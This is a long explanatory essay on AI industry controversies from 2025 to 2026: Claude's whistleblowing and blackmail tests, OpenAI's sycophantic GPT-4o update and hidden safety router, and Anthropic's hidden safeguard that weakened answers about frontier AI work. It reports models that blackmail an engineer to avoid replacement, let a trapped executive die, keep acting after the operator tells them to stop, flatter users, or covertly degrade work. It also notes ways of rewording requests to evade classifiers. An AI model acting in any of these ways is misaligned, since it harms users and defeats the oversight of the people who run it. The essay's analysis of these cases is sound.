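More usefully, Theo tested competing models. He got OpenAI's o4-mini to behave the same way after 15 minutes of work, and then did the same with xAI's Grok 3 mini. The journalist Kelsey Piper reproduced the behaviour with OpenAI's o3. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* describes SnitchBench, a benchmark for this tendency, and repeats Simon Willison's conclusion that models given evidence of fraud and an email tool "pretty much all will" report it.

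So the strongest form of the charge applies to capable AI agents in general, and a customer who left Claude for ChatGPT in protest gained no protection. The risk to an ordinary user was probably tiny, and leaving a few words out of the system prompt made it smaller still, but nobody in the industry knew how to remove it. Jim Babcock, another commentator, thought removing it might require giving something else up. He told readers to pick two of three qualities: acting independently, being moral, and never trying to report egregious wrongdoing.

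### The blackmail test

The same system card described a test that became more famous. Opus 4 was again an assistant at a fictional company. It had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. The system prompt told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In 84% of the runs where the emails said the new system shared its values, Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

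Anthropic had arranged the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When Opus 4 had other choices, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The 84% rate therefore applies only to one very narrow situation. Matt Popovich, a critic of the AI safety movement, argued that the researchers had goaded the model into a role. He thought the test even counted against the movement, which had argued that AI would do such things unprompted. Mowshowitz agreed that the researchers had goaded the model but thought it important that goading worked.

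Anthropic made the scenario lurid on purpose. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point had been to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". This weakens the complaint that the press sensationalised a dry technical finding. The intent to shock does not make the finding false, but Anthropic should have expected people to be shocked.

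Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers. Green's *When AI Blackmail Goes Viral* reports that in a standard scenario, Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%. Telling the models not to do such things reduced Claude's rate to 37%. Green also reports that Claude misbehaved more when it judged the situation to be real than when it judged it to be a test, which makes the artificial setting less reassuring than it first appears. However, Willison noted when the study came out that Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

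The findings caused alarm again nine months after the launch. Daisy McGregor, Anthropic's head of UK policy, had discussed AI risk at a conference in Australia on 4 December 2025. The organisers' account, The Strategist's *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025), reports that she had become far more optimistic about avoiding catastrophe and does not mention blackmail. But in February 2026 the campaign group ControlAI posted a short clip in which she said the model might blackmail an engineer who was going to shut it off. The host asked whether it had also been "ready to kill someone". She said yes, and called this a massive concern. According to Green, the clip was viewed 3.7 million times.

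NDTV (2026) said that Claude "went rogue" under simulated pressure and planned an engineer's murder. The blackmail section of the system card doesn't mention killing. McGregor was more likely referring to the study of 16 models, which included an even more contrived scenario in which most of the models were willing to cancel the emergency alert for an executive trapped in a server room. The clip also spread days after Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Some of the alarm may have been about the company's internal state as much as about the tests.

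Anthropic later blamed the blackmail on fictional stories online, according to *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026). Musk responded by suggesting, without giving specifics, that he might be partly to blame (Fortune, 2026). If Anthropic's explanation is right, the model learned the behaviour from its training text, and nobody at the company wanted it. That again clears the company of bad intentions but suggests it had less control over its product.

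### Does the anger punish the wrong company?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who rarely defends AI companies and believes that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, told people to stop attacking Anthropic over the Opus 4 results. The company had voluntarily looked for bad behaviour and reported it. He thought anger could only teach Anthropic to keep quiet, because nobody knew how to build better-behaved models. He suggested that people blame OpenAI for failing to find or report the same thing, and ask governments for independent observers whose reports no company could stop.

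Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, expected more companies to hide their results now. David Manheim compared Anthropic to the only carmaker that publishes how many people its cars kill or injure. Such a carmaker would look far more dangerous than its competitors, but it would also have the clearest incentive to improve. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind praised the openness and said it helped researchers at other companies make their own models safer. Nanda works for a direct competitor, which makes his praise somewhat more credible, although his colleagues also benefit from research that Anthropic pays for.

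One user wrote that he was giving up Claude, although he accepted that OpenAI might be doing the same as Anthropic, because "I only KNOW about Anthropic". By that reasoning, a company can keep a customer by not looking for problems. Another commentator said that if he ran Anthropic he would have dismissed Bowman at once, a reaction that could discourage other researchers from posting their findings.

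Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, likewise feared that the backlash would make other companies less forthcoming. She pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card and that Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. But those events were in April and March 2025, before the backlash against Opus 4, so the companies must have had other reasons. Anthropic kept publishing such tests after the backlash, including a behavioural audit and tests of agentic misalignment in its *System Card Addendum* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4.1 that August.

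It is plausible that backlash discourages publication, but this is hard to prove because outsiders can't count the tests that companies decide not to run or report. Bowman's rewording is direct evidence of a smaller effect, since he changed how he described a result because of how people had used it. Controlled experiments are also needed to test whether openness reduces the wider public's trust in a developer, because posts on X overrepresent angry people.

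Critics reasonably answered that disclosing a fault does not excuse it. If it did, a company could release any model by documenting its faults first. Yudkowsky himself thought it fair to attack Anthropic for training a more powerful model at all. Ladish, who asked people not to punish Bowman for reporting the behaviour, also thought it fair to argue that Anthropic should not have released a model that might still show it. People can credit the company for the report and criticise it for the release, but much of the anger in May 2025, and some of the defence, failed to separate the two.

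Green also complains that a 120-page technical document hardly counts as telling the public. He points out that a carmaker that finds a dangerous airbag writes to every owner in plain language instead of leaving the news in a specifications manual. The comparison is a bit strained, because carmakers recall cars that can injure people in normal driving, whereas Anthropic knew of no real victim. The warning in the card was probably adequate for developers who write system prompts, but the people who use their products had little chance of seeing it.

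Goldman wanted companies to publish more and to provide context, but admitted that nobody had worked out how to do both. Bowman tried to do both in a thread, but the attempt failed because the context was in an adjacent post.

### What Anthropic now tells Claude to do

Anthropic has since adopted a rule close to what its critics wanted. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company tries to train into its models, asks Claude to rule out, at least for now, reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. It gives as reasons that the model's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. Claude may still voice concerns, refuse to continue a task, or use a reporting channel that someone with the proper authority has opened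 to it.

In the constitution, Askell and colleagues keep the idea that had unsettled people in 2025. They accept that Claude could in principle be justified in reporting very serious misconduct once it has exhausted its other options. They present the current ban on such reporting as a response to present conditions, so customers who share Ladish's view that an AI should never do this can't be sure the ban will last.

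A written rule also does not guarantee how the model will behave. In July 2026, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which Anthropic was preparing to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem with leadership. A fictional version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence, rejected the concerns and told Claude to stop. Claude carried on, helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on ways to blow the whistle.

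Coaching a person differs from emailing a regulator, and an employee who discovers a real cover-up might welcome the help. But the lead researcher said the findings exposed serious gaps in control and accountability. Mostaque had complained in 2025 that customers could not count on Claude to stay on their side, and in this simulation Anthropic's own chief executive could not count on that either.

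## What has OpenAI tested on ChatGPT users, and how did they respond?

Three weeks before the dispute over Claude Opus 4, OpenAI had to explain an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company had tested the update on some users before releasing it. That same spring, OpenAI published research on volunteers and on millions of ordinary conversations, which it had used software to search for signs of emotion. In September, it began testing a safeguard that users could not decline.

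### The update that users preferred

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. People soon noticed that its responses praised them extravagantly. One user quoted the response "You are divine and chosen" in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and validated people's doubts. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy, and it can be dangerous when the person seeking approval is unwell.

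OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Late in training, OpenAI has the model answer sample prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals measure things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. That signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early view was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

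The company then ran an A/B test on a small number of users. Its A/B tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the test was badly suited to catching sycophancy, because it scored the model partly on the same kind of approval it had just been trained to win. Someone who asks whether to quit her job tonight may give an enthusiastic yes a thumbs-up, but that rating doesn't show how she feels about the answer a month later. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its shorter first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

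Experienced staff at OpenAI try out each model by hand before launch, and a few reported that this one felt "slightly off". Some were more worried about its changed tone and style, and nobody explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that might have confirmed the suspicion. It weighed the staff's impressions against good test scores and satisfied users, and launched the update because the users were satisfied.

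By Sunday OpenAI had realized that the update was a mistake. It changed the system prompt that night to tone the model down, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the faulty version reached far more people than the A/B test had.

According to *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, the critics included Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, and Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. Shear warned that models tuned to please people can behave dangerously. Hugging Face hosts open models that compete with ChatGPT, so Delangue stood to gain from the criticism, but OpenAI's own review largely supports it.

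OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. Another user in the forum thread wanted a change log and the option to postpone or decline updates. Willison (2025) called the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, which he compared to the reports engineers write after a service failure. Neither Willison nor the forum user complained about the A/B test itself.

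OpenAI promised to announce even subtle changes, to offer some early tests to users who opt in, and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if its A/B test results look good. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. It published that reason in its *Model Release Notes*.

### The study with the MIT Media Lab

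OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance before it launched the April update, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The research began with Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that early testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. In late 2024 the company and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial with volunteers, and OpenAI analysed a much larger set of ordinary users' conversations.

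*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the results for the 981 people who completed the trial. They had given informed consent, an ethics board had approved the plan, and each received $100 for finishing. More than 1,500 others started the trial but did not complete it, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025).

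Each volunteer got a specially prepared ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, an emotionally engaging voice, or a more distant and professional voice. They also assigned some people a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others an impersonal one, while the rest could talk about anything, which made nine groups in all. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

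After four weeks, the volunteers were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. ChatGPT may not have caused either change, because the trial had no group without a chatbot and the time of year could explain both. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those who talked to either of its voices ended up a little less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, though this advantage faded with heavier use. Those who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chatted freely, but less dependent on the chatbot.

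People who spent longer with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But the volunteers chose how long to talk, so the random assignment does not support this finding, and something else in their lives may have caused both the longer use and the worse outcomes. The link was also modest. The correlation between time spent and change in socialising was -0.22, so time spent accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that outcome. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial is weak evidence about people who talk to ChatGPT for hours.

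To find such people, Phang and colleagues ran software over more than 3 million real conversations. Each day they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in Advanced Voice Mode to a group of heavy users, which they compared with randomly chosen users of the same mode. A language model answered set questions about each conversation, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. The researchers looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, over three months. They also surveyed both groups through a pop-up and received 4,076 replies.

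Most heavy users showed hardly any signs of emotional attachment, but the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden these people, just as Facebook's average could have hidden anyone its mood experiment hurt. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT had caused the attachment, because they knew too little about the rest of these users' lives.

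No human read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels that the software produced. The data weren't anonymous, however, because the researchers linked the labels to an internal identifier for each user so that they could track people over time and match them with their survey answers. The volunteers in the trial had explicitly agreed to individual analysis, but for ordinary users the researchers relied on OpenAI's data policy.

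They set a stricter standard for experiments on emotional well-being, which they think ChatGPT users should know about and opt in to, particularly if the researchers are looking for harm. That was one reason to recruit volunteers instead of quietly giving some customers a more engaging voice.

In response to the findings, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested reminding users in very long sessions to take a break. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not act on the suggestion for months. The study did have gaps, but a reminder to take a break is so mild that it hardly needs proof of harm.

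### The model that changed mid-conversation

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through the context at length before they answer, and OpenAI's tests had found that they applied its safety rules more consistently. The plan was public, but users found out from their own chats that the routing had begun.

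On 27 September someone posted technical data on X showing that ChatGPT had passed messages to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not announced. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges with a chatbot that the tester had named Nexus. The selected model answered when the tester wrote "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model took over when the tester made the same request with praise and the chatbot's name added, writing "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me". Questions about the chatbot's own personality could also trigger the switch.

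The 48 exchanges show that the system sometimes reacted to plain friendliness. Lex called the evidence irrefutable, but it came from one tester and cannot show how the system treated most people. The Decoder reported that other users had confirmed similar results, and that another model appeared to handle requests that might be illegal.

In the statement Willison reproduced, Nick Turley acknowledged the "strong reactions to 4o responses". He described the triggers as "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more than acute distress. He also compared the system to the one that sends difficult questions to reasoning models. The comparison doesn't quite work, because people who select GPT-4o have asked for a specific model rather than letting ChatGPT pick one for hard questions.

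Because each switch could last for a single message, users who relied on asking ChatGPT which model was active would have had to ask after every reply. Some users could see the switch without asking. An undated post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, describes a label showing that GPT-5 had answered while the menu still displayed GPT-4o, with no explanation on the screen.

Many GPT-4o users were already unhappy because OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default in August. They found the new model cold and demanded the old one back, according to *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. They had chosen GPT-4o for its manner, and the router now replaced it in the conversations where that manner mattered most to them. The forum post is a complaint about flatter, more filtered replies in creative and emotional writing.

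Many users also felt that they were not getting what they paid for. *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* reports that OpenAI's support staff said the switching was a test, and asks for a way to lock a chat to one model. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes another user who called the model menu "basically UI theater". Nield confirmed that users could not turn the routing off, and compared this to watching television with the parental controls locked on and no children in the house.

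### Choice, honesty and people in distress

OpenAI had a serious reason for the switch, and many experts and users welcomed it. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users that spring, and 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people.

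Clinicians also compared how GPT-4o and a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI updated in early October responded in difficult conversations. The updated model gave 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide, and 39% fewer about psychosis, mania and similar problems. The clinicians did not always agree on which answers were undesired, but the differences are large.

On OpenAI's own automated test, the August version of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in only 27% of difficult mental health conversations, compared with 92% for the updated version. These results support moving people off GPT-4o, but only from 3 October, when OpenAI began sending messages in such conversations to the updated GPT-5 Instant, which also answered faster. The routing began in September, before the update existed. At that time it used reasoning models or a special version of GPT-5, which may have done much better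 than 27%, but the published comparison does not cover them.

Most of the people the router caught may not have been in danger, even though some users were. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that detecting rare cases requires tolerating some false positives. Suppose that 150 out of 100,000 users are at risk, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 135 people who are at risk and about 1,000 who are not. Both sides could then be right, because the company would be protecting most of the people who needed it, but nearly nine out of ten of those it rerouted would not have needed protection.

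Users' complaint about choice is reasonable, but if everyone could turn the router off, some of the people who most needed it would do so. The April update had shown that people may prefer a model that is bad for them, and someone developing a delusion might well choose the model that agrees with them. A narrower trigger would probably have calmed much of the anger without an opt-out, because so many of the complaints were about harmless messages triggering the router.

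The users had the better argument about honesty. OpenAI could have put a clear notice beside each rerouted answer while still protecting the same people. A notice might make a distressed person feel diagnosed, and some people would reword their messages to get the old model back, but OpenAI gave neither reason in its September announcement or in Turley's statement.

The company also did not meet the standard that Phang and colleagues had set in the spring. Turley called the system a test, it dealt with emotional well-being, and no users had opted in. OpenAI could answer that it was trying to prevent harm rather than study it, but users' experience was the same either way.

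### What OpenAI tells users in 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, which ended the argument over that model. Ordinary users can't tell from OpenAI's release notes whether ChatGPT still routes emotional messages to a different model. The *Model Release Notes* run to August 2026 but last mention this routing in October 2025, when OpenAI repeated that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The *ChatGPT release notes* for late September and October 2026 don't mention it either, though they list which GPT-6 models come with each subscription.

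OpenAI has also made unannounced changes by accident. In January 2026 it shortened GPT-5.2's reasoning time on some settings because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It unintentionally shortened the "Extended" setting too, which people choose for harder questions, and didn't restore it for more than three weeks, until 4 February. In an entry that day, OpenAI explained the mistake and said that such adjustments come from ongoing experiments.

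In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that only become clear over time. In internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without them. This suggests the summaries don't make ordinary chats worse, but after the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, nobody should treat users' preferences as evidence of safety.

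Users get better notice when they ask about hacking or biology. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it routed suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. It was still refining the notifications, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI tells users that some requests to GPT-5.6, released in July, need extra safety checks, and offers to retry them on a faster but possibly less capable model. Developers who connect their own software to the models get an error code if OpenAI suspends their access over suspected hacking. Notebookcheck reports that with GPT-6 Astra, ChatGPT asks the user to review a flagged action before it continues.

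OpenAI gives clearer notice to a possible attacker than to a lonely person whose message was answered by a different model. The usual argument for secrecy would predict the opposite, since a lonely person gains nothing dangerous from learning about the switch, while an attacker can learn from a visible block. Anthropic hid a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 for that reason.

Some adjustments remain hard to see even there. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the company can make the model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Those users will see the refusals, but the overview does not promise to tell them that someone else could have got an answer to the same question.

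## What followed when Anthropic hid a safeguard from users of Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several new safeguards. Most notify the user when they activate. One was hidden, and Anthropic designed it to make the model worse at work that some customers were paying for. Researchers were furious, and within about two days Anthropic apologised and replaced it with a visible version. In November, developers accused Claude of sabotaging their projects, and some people cited the June safeguard as evidence.

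### What the system card announced

The hidden safeguard applied to requests about "frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced large language models. It was not aimed at work such as adding a chatbot to a shop's website. Willison (2026) reproduced the passage from the original system card, which gave three examples: pretraining pipelines, which feed a new model the vast amount of text it first learns from; distributed training infrastructure, which spreads that work over thousands of chips; and the design of machine-learning accelerators, which are the chips themselves.

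Fable still answered these requests, but Anthropic limited the quality of its answers. The card listed three techniques. Prompt modification alters the request before the model processes it, for example by adding an instruction to stay general. Steering vectors are sets of numbers that shift the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction as it writes. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on that the company can switch on for particular requests. The passage did not specify which technique Anthropic used for which requests, or how much worse the answers would be.

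Early prototypes of the safeguard disrupted the model more than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic wrote in the amended card that the prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in deployed copies of Mythos 5, the same model without some of Fable's restrictions. The launched version caused no more apparent distress than the model showed without the safeguard.

Users who read the card could learn that the safeguard existed, but not whether it had affected them. The card stated that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not switch to another model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* also quotes the card's assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully to user requests". This is hard to reconcile with a safeguard meant to make the help less useful.

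Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The amended card no longer includes this estimate. The share of those organisations' own requests affected could be much higher, depending on how heavily they used the model. If they sent 0.1% of all requests, Anthropic would be weakening its answers to about 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 1% of all requests, the figure would be about 3%.

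### Frontier development, not distillation

News reports soon confused the hidden safeguard with the visible ones. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation did not disclose this. The original card contradicts both statements. The visible safeguards did the rerouting. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, they passed it to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user.

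Huxiu (虎嗅网), in *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), described the hidden safeguard as a defence against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) as well as against AI development. But the original card listed distillation among the topics with visible safeguards and treated frontier development separately. A laboratory could therefore trigger the hidden safeguard by asking for help with its own training code, even if it copied none of Claude's answers.

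Readers of the amended card could easily get this wrong, because it lists all four topics together with the same visible fallback. Only its list of changes and a section on the model's welfare still refer to the first version.

Anthropic had disclosed the measure, though deep in the system card, and Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. Engadget's mistake about the documentation wrongly suggests that the row began when researchers noticed the model behaving oddly and exposed the measure. The prominent critics were responding to that disclosure, and none of those in the coverage produced an answer from the model that they could show Anthropic had weakened. This is only weak evidence that the safeguard did no harm, since Anthropic had built it so that users wouldn't notice.

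### Why researchers objected

The AI researcher Ethan Caballero wrote in a post that the reaction was the angriest he had ever seen from AI researchers (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*). The critics agreed that the secrecy was wrong but disagreed about whether Anthropic should restrict this kind of work at all.

Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, was mainly angry about the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepted that Anthropic had the right to impose the visible safeguards, even if they were frustrating. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". He wrote that he could no longer trust Fable in his profession, and asked why Anthropic had not simply used a classifier to downgrade the affected requests openly.

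Lambert also worried that a model might next silently manipulate a workplace it considered unsafe, though he acknowledged that Anthropic had not done this. Yet the company's risk assessment for the model lists "undermining R&D within other high-resource AI developers" among the ways a misaligned model could cause disaster, and with the hidden safeguard Anthropic deliberately did a mild version of the same thing. In that part of the assessment, the original card had a footnote about the alignment of models with these safeguards. Anthropic removed the footnote after changing the safeguards.

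Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, worried about the reputation of AI safety. Goldman quotes him as saying that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". This objection would hold even if the safeguard never weakened an answer. People who come to see one safety measure as a cover for competition may also resist the measures against bioweapons and hacking. Anthropic calls the measure "our competitive use safeguards" in a heading of the amended card, which gives them some evidence for that view.

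Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself, so telling users about it does not address his concern. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried, and that AI would still advance but power would become more unequal.

Behnam Neyshabur, the former Anthropic researcher, imagined the model telling a scientist working on Alzheimer's disease that it was "becoming a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part". The example exaggerates what the card announced, because a model that predicts disease is not a frontier language model. The hidden safeguard should have affected a medical researcher only through a false positive. But nobody outside Anthropic could check how often false positives occurred, so Neyshabur's readers could not rule one out.

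Some commentators thought the restriction was legitimate. Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had good reasons, even if competition was one of them, not to want others developing frontier models with Fable, but that hiding the restriction was a serious mistake. Willison found the justification "pretty science-fiction". After the reversal, Willison (2026) wrote that it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

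### Narrow and hidden, or broad and visible

Anthropic imposed the restriction because it feared that Fable might speed up AI development elsewhere and help other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical block would also stop the customers most willing to break that ban. The argument makes sense if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, but a critic like Howard would not take that on trust.

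Anthropic hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one. For example, an engineer at a rival company might see the safeguard block his request for code to train a language model on 10,000 chips, then get past it by calling the project a weather simulation. To stop him, Anthropic would have to flag similar weather simulations, and the safeguard would start to affect real meteorologists.

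A hidden safeguard gives engineers less reason to reword a request, so the classifier can focus on obvious requests. Figures from the launch are consistent with this. Lambert quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no visible fallback, so up to 5% did. That upper limit is more than a hundred times the 0.03% forecast for the hidden measure. The comparison is rough because one figure is a share of sessions and the other a share of traffic, and because the visible safeguards cover much broader subjects.

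The visible safeguards could be very intrusive in technical work. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, the model hit a safety refusal and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5.

But secrecy makes each false positive more harmful, because a meteorologist who isn't notified may build on bad code for weeks. Secrecy also works least well against the most capable opponents. A large laboratory can test Fable on problems the laboratory has already solved and compare the results with those of other models, and every laboratory could learn from the system card that it might need to. A graduate student can't afford to do this, so the hidden safeguard would probably have been hardest to detect for the people Anthropic was least worried about.

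A delayed notice might have kept much of the benefit of secrecy. If Anthropic had sent each organisation a count every Friday of the requests it had weakened, an attacker would have learned little about which wording had failed, but an honest customer would have known to check that week's work.

On 10 June Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible, and admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 and users would be notified, as they already were for biology and cybersecurity requests. Developers who connect their own software to Fable would get a refusal with a reason, or could choose to have Opus answer automatically. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

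Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible to users, although more innocent people may have run into it than before. Lambert got the classifier he had asked for and credited the company with acting quickly, but said this did "not fully address the trust that has been broken". Anthropic apologized for misjudging a balance, as if it had made an engineering error, while many of its critics thought it had been dishonest. Peter Kim's research suggests that apologies work less well for dishonesty.

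### How likely is a poor answer to be deliberate?

Customers had suspected Anthropic of quietly making its products worse even before Fable. Goldman recalls a wave of complaints earlier in 2026, when the company changed its coding tool, Claude Code, with little publicity and developers said it performed worse.

Suppose that 5% of ordinary answers are poor, and that every weakened answer is poor. If Anthropic weakens a share *w* of requests, the chance that any particular poor answer is deliberate is:

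*w* ÷ (*w* + 0.05 × (1 − *w*))

The number before the division sign is the share of requests that get a deliberately poor answer. The part in brackets adds the answers that are poor by accident.

If customers of every kind send 100,000 requests, Anthropic weakens 30 of the answers, at a rate of 0.03%, and about 5,000 of the other answers are poor anyway. Deliberate weakening therefore accounts for 30 of roughly 5,030 poor answers, or 0.6%. A typical customer who blames a bad answer on deliberate weakening is almost certainly wrong.

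Now suppose that Anthropic weakens its model's answers to 10% of the requests from a researcher who builds language models. If she sends 1,000 requests, 100 get deliberately weakened answers, and 45 of the other 900 get poor answers by accident. If she blamed the company for all 145 poor answers, she would be right about 100 of them, or 69%. Anthropic forecast that the safeguard would mainly affect a few organisations, so it is plausible that some customers were in her position, but the safeguard gave them no way to find out.

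These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Research problems are hard, and perhaps 30% of ordinary answers to them are poor. The researcher would then get 270 accidentally poor answers and 100 deliberately poor ones, and the chance that a given poor answer was deliberate would fall to 27%. If ordinary answers failed at the original rate but weakening spoiled only half of the answers it affected, the chance would fall to about 53%.

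Once Anthropic stops the practice, the chance that a poor answer is deliberate is zero, but the researcher has only the company's word that it has stopped. Suppose she mostly believes it but thinks there is a one in ten chance that it secretly weakens its answers to 10% of her requests. With the original 5% failure rate, even this small doubt means she should give any poor answer about a one in six chance of being deliberate.

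### The accusations of November 2026

On 24 November, Pietro Schirano, who runs the design company MagicPath and is a former Anthropic contractor, wrote on X that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of AI research. He had built a tool called DoNotSabotage, which passed Claude's work to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini Neon instead. Nearly 3 million people saw the post, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Pearl reports that many users in a Reddit thread described the same experience and broadly considered it anticompetitive.

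The most detailed technical complaint came from a developer known as Astropulse, who works on AI for pixel art. He doubted Schirano at first, but then compared two image models trained on his own work, one with code by Claude and the other by Gemini Neon. Claude's version produced worse pictures after 24,000 training steps than Neon's did after 4,000.

Huxiu describes three faults in Claude's code. It froze the part of the model that handles text descriptions, against an explicit instruction, so that part stopped learning. It wasted time by recalculating the numerical form of those descriptions at every step instead of storing it. It also repeated a procedure for combining small batches of examples four to six times per step, which slowed training. Freezing the text part might explain the worse pictures, but the recalculation can't, because it shouldn't affect what the model learns in a given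 number of steps.

Astropulse then had Gemini Neon audit his other projects, and concluded that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". Removing Claude's changes made his software run 1.6 times faster. That speedup is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't prove that Claude slowed the code deliberately, because programmers often write slow code by accident.

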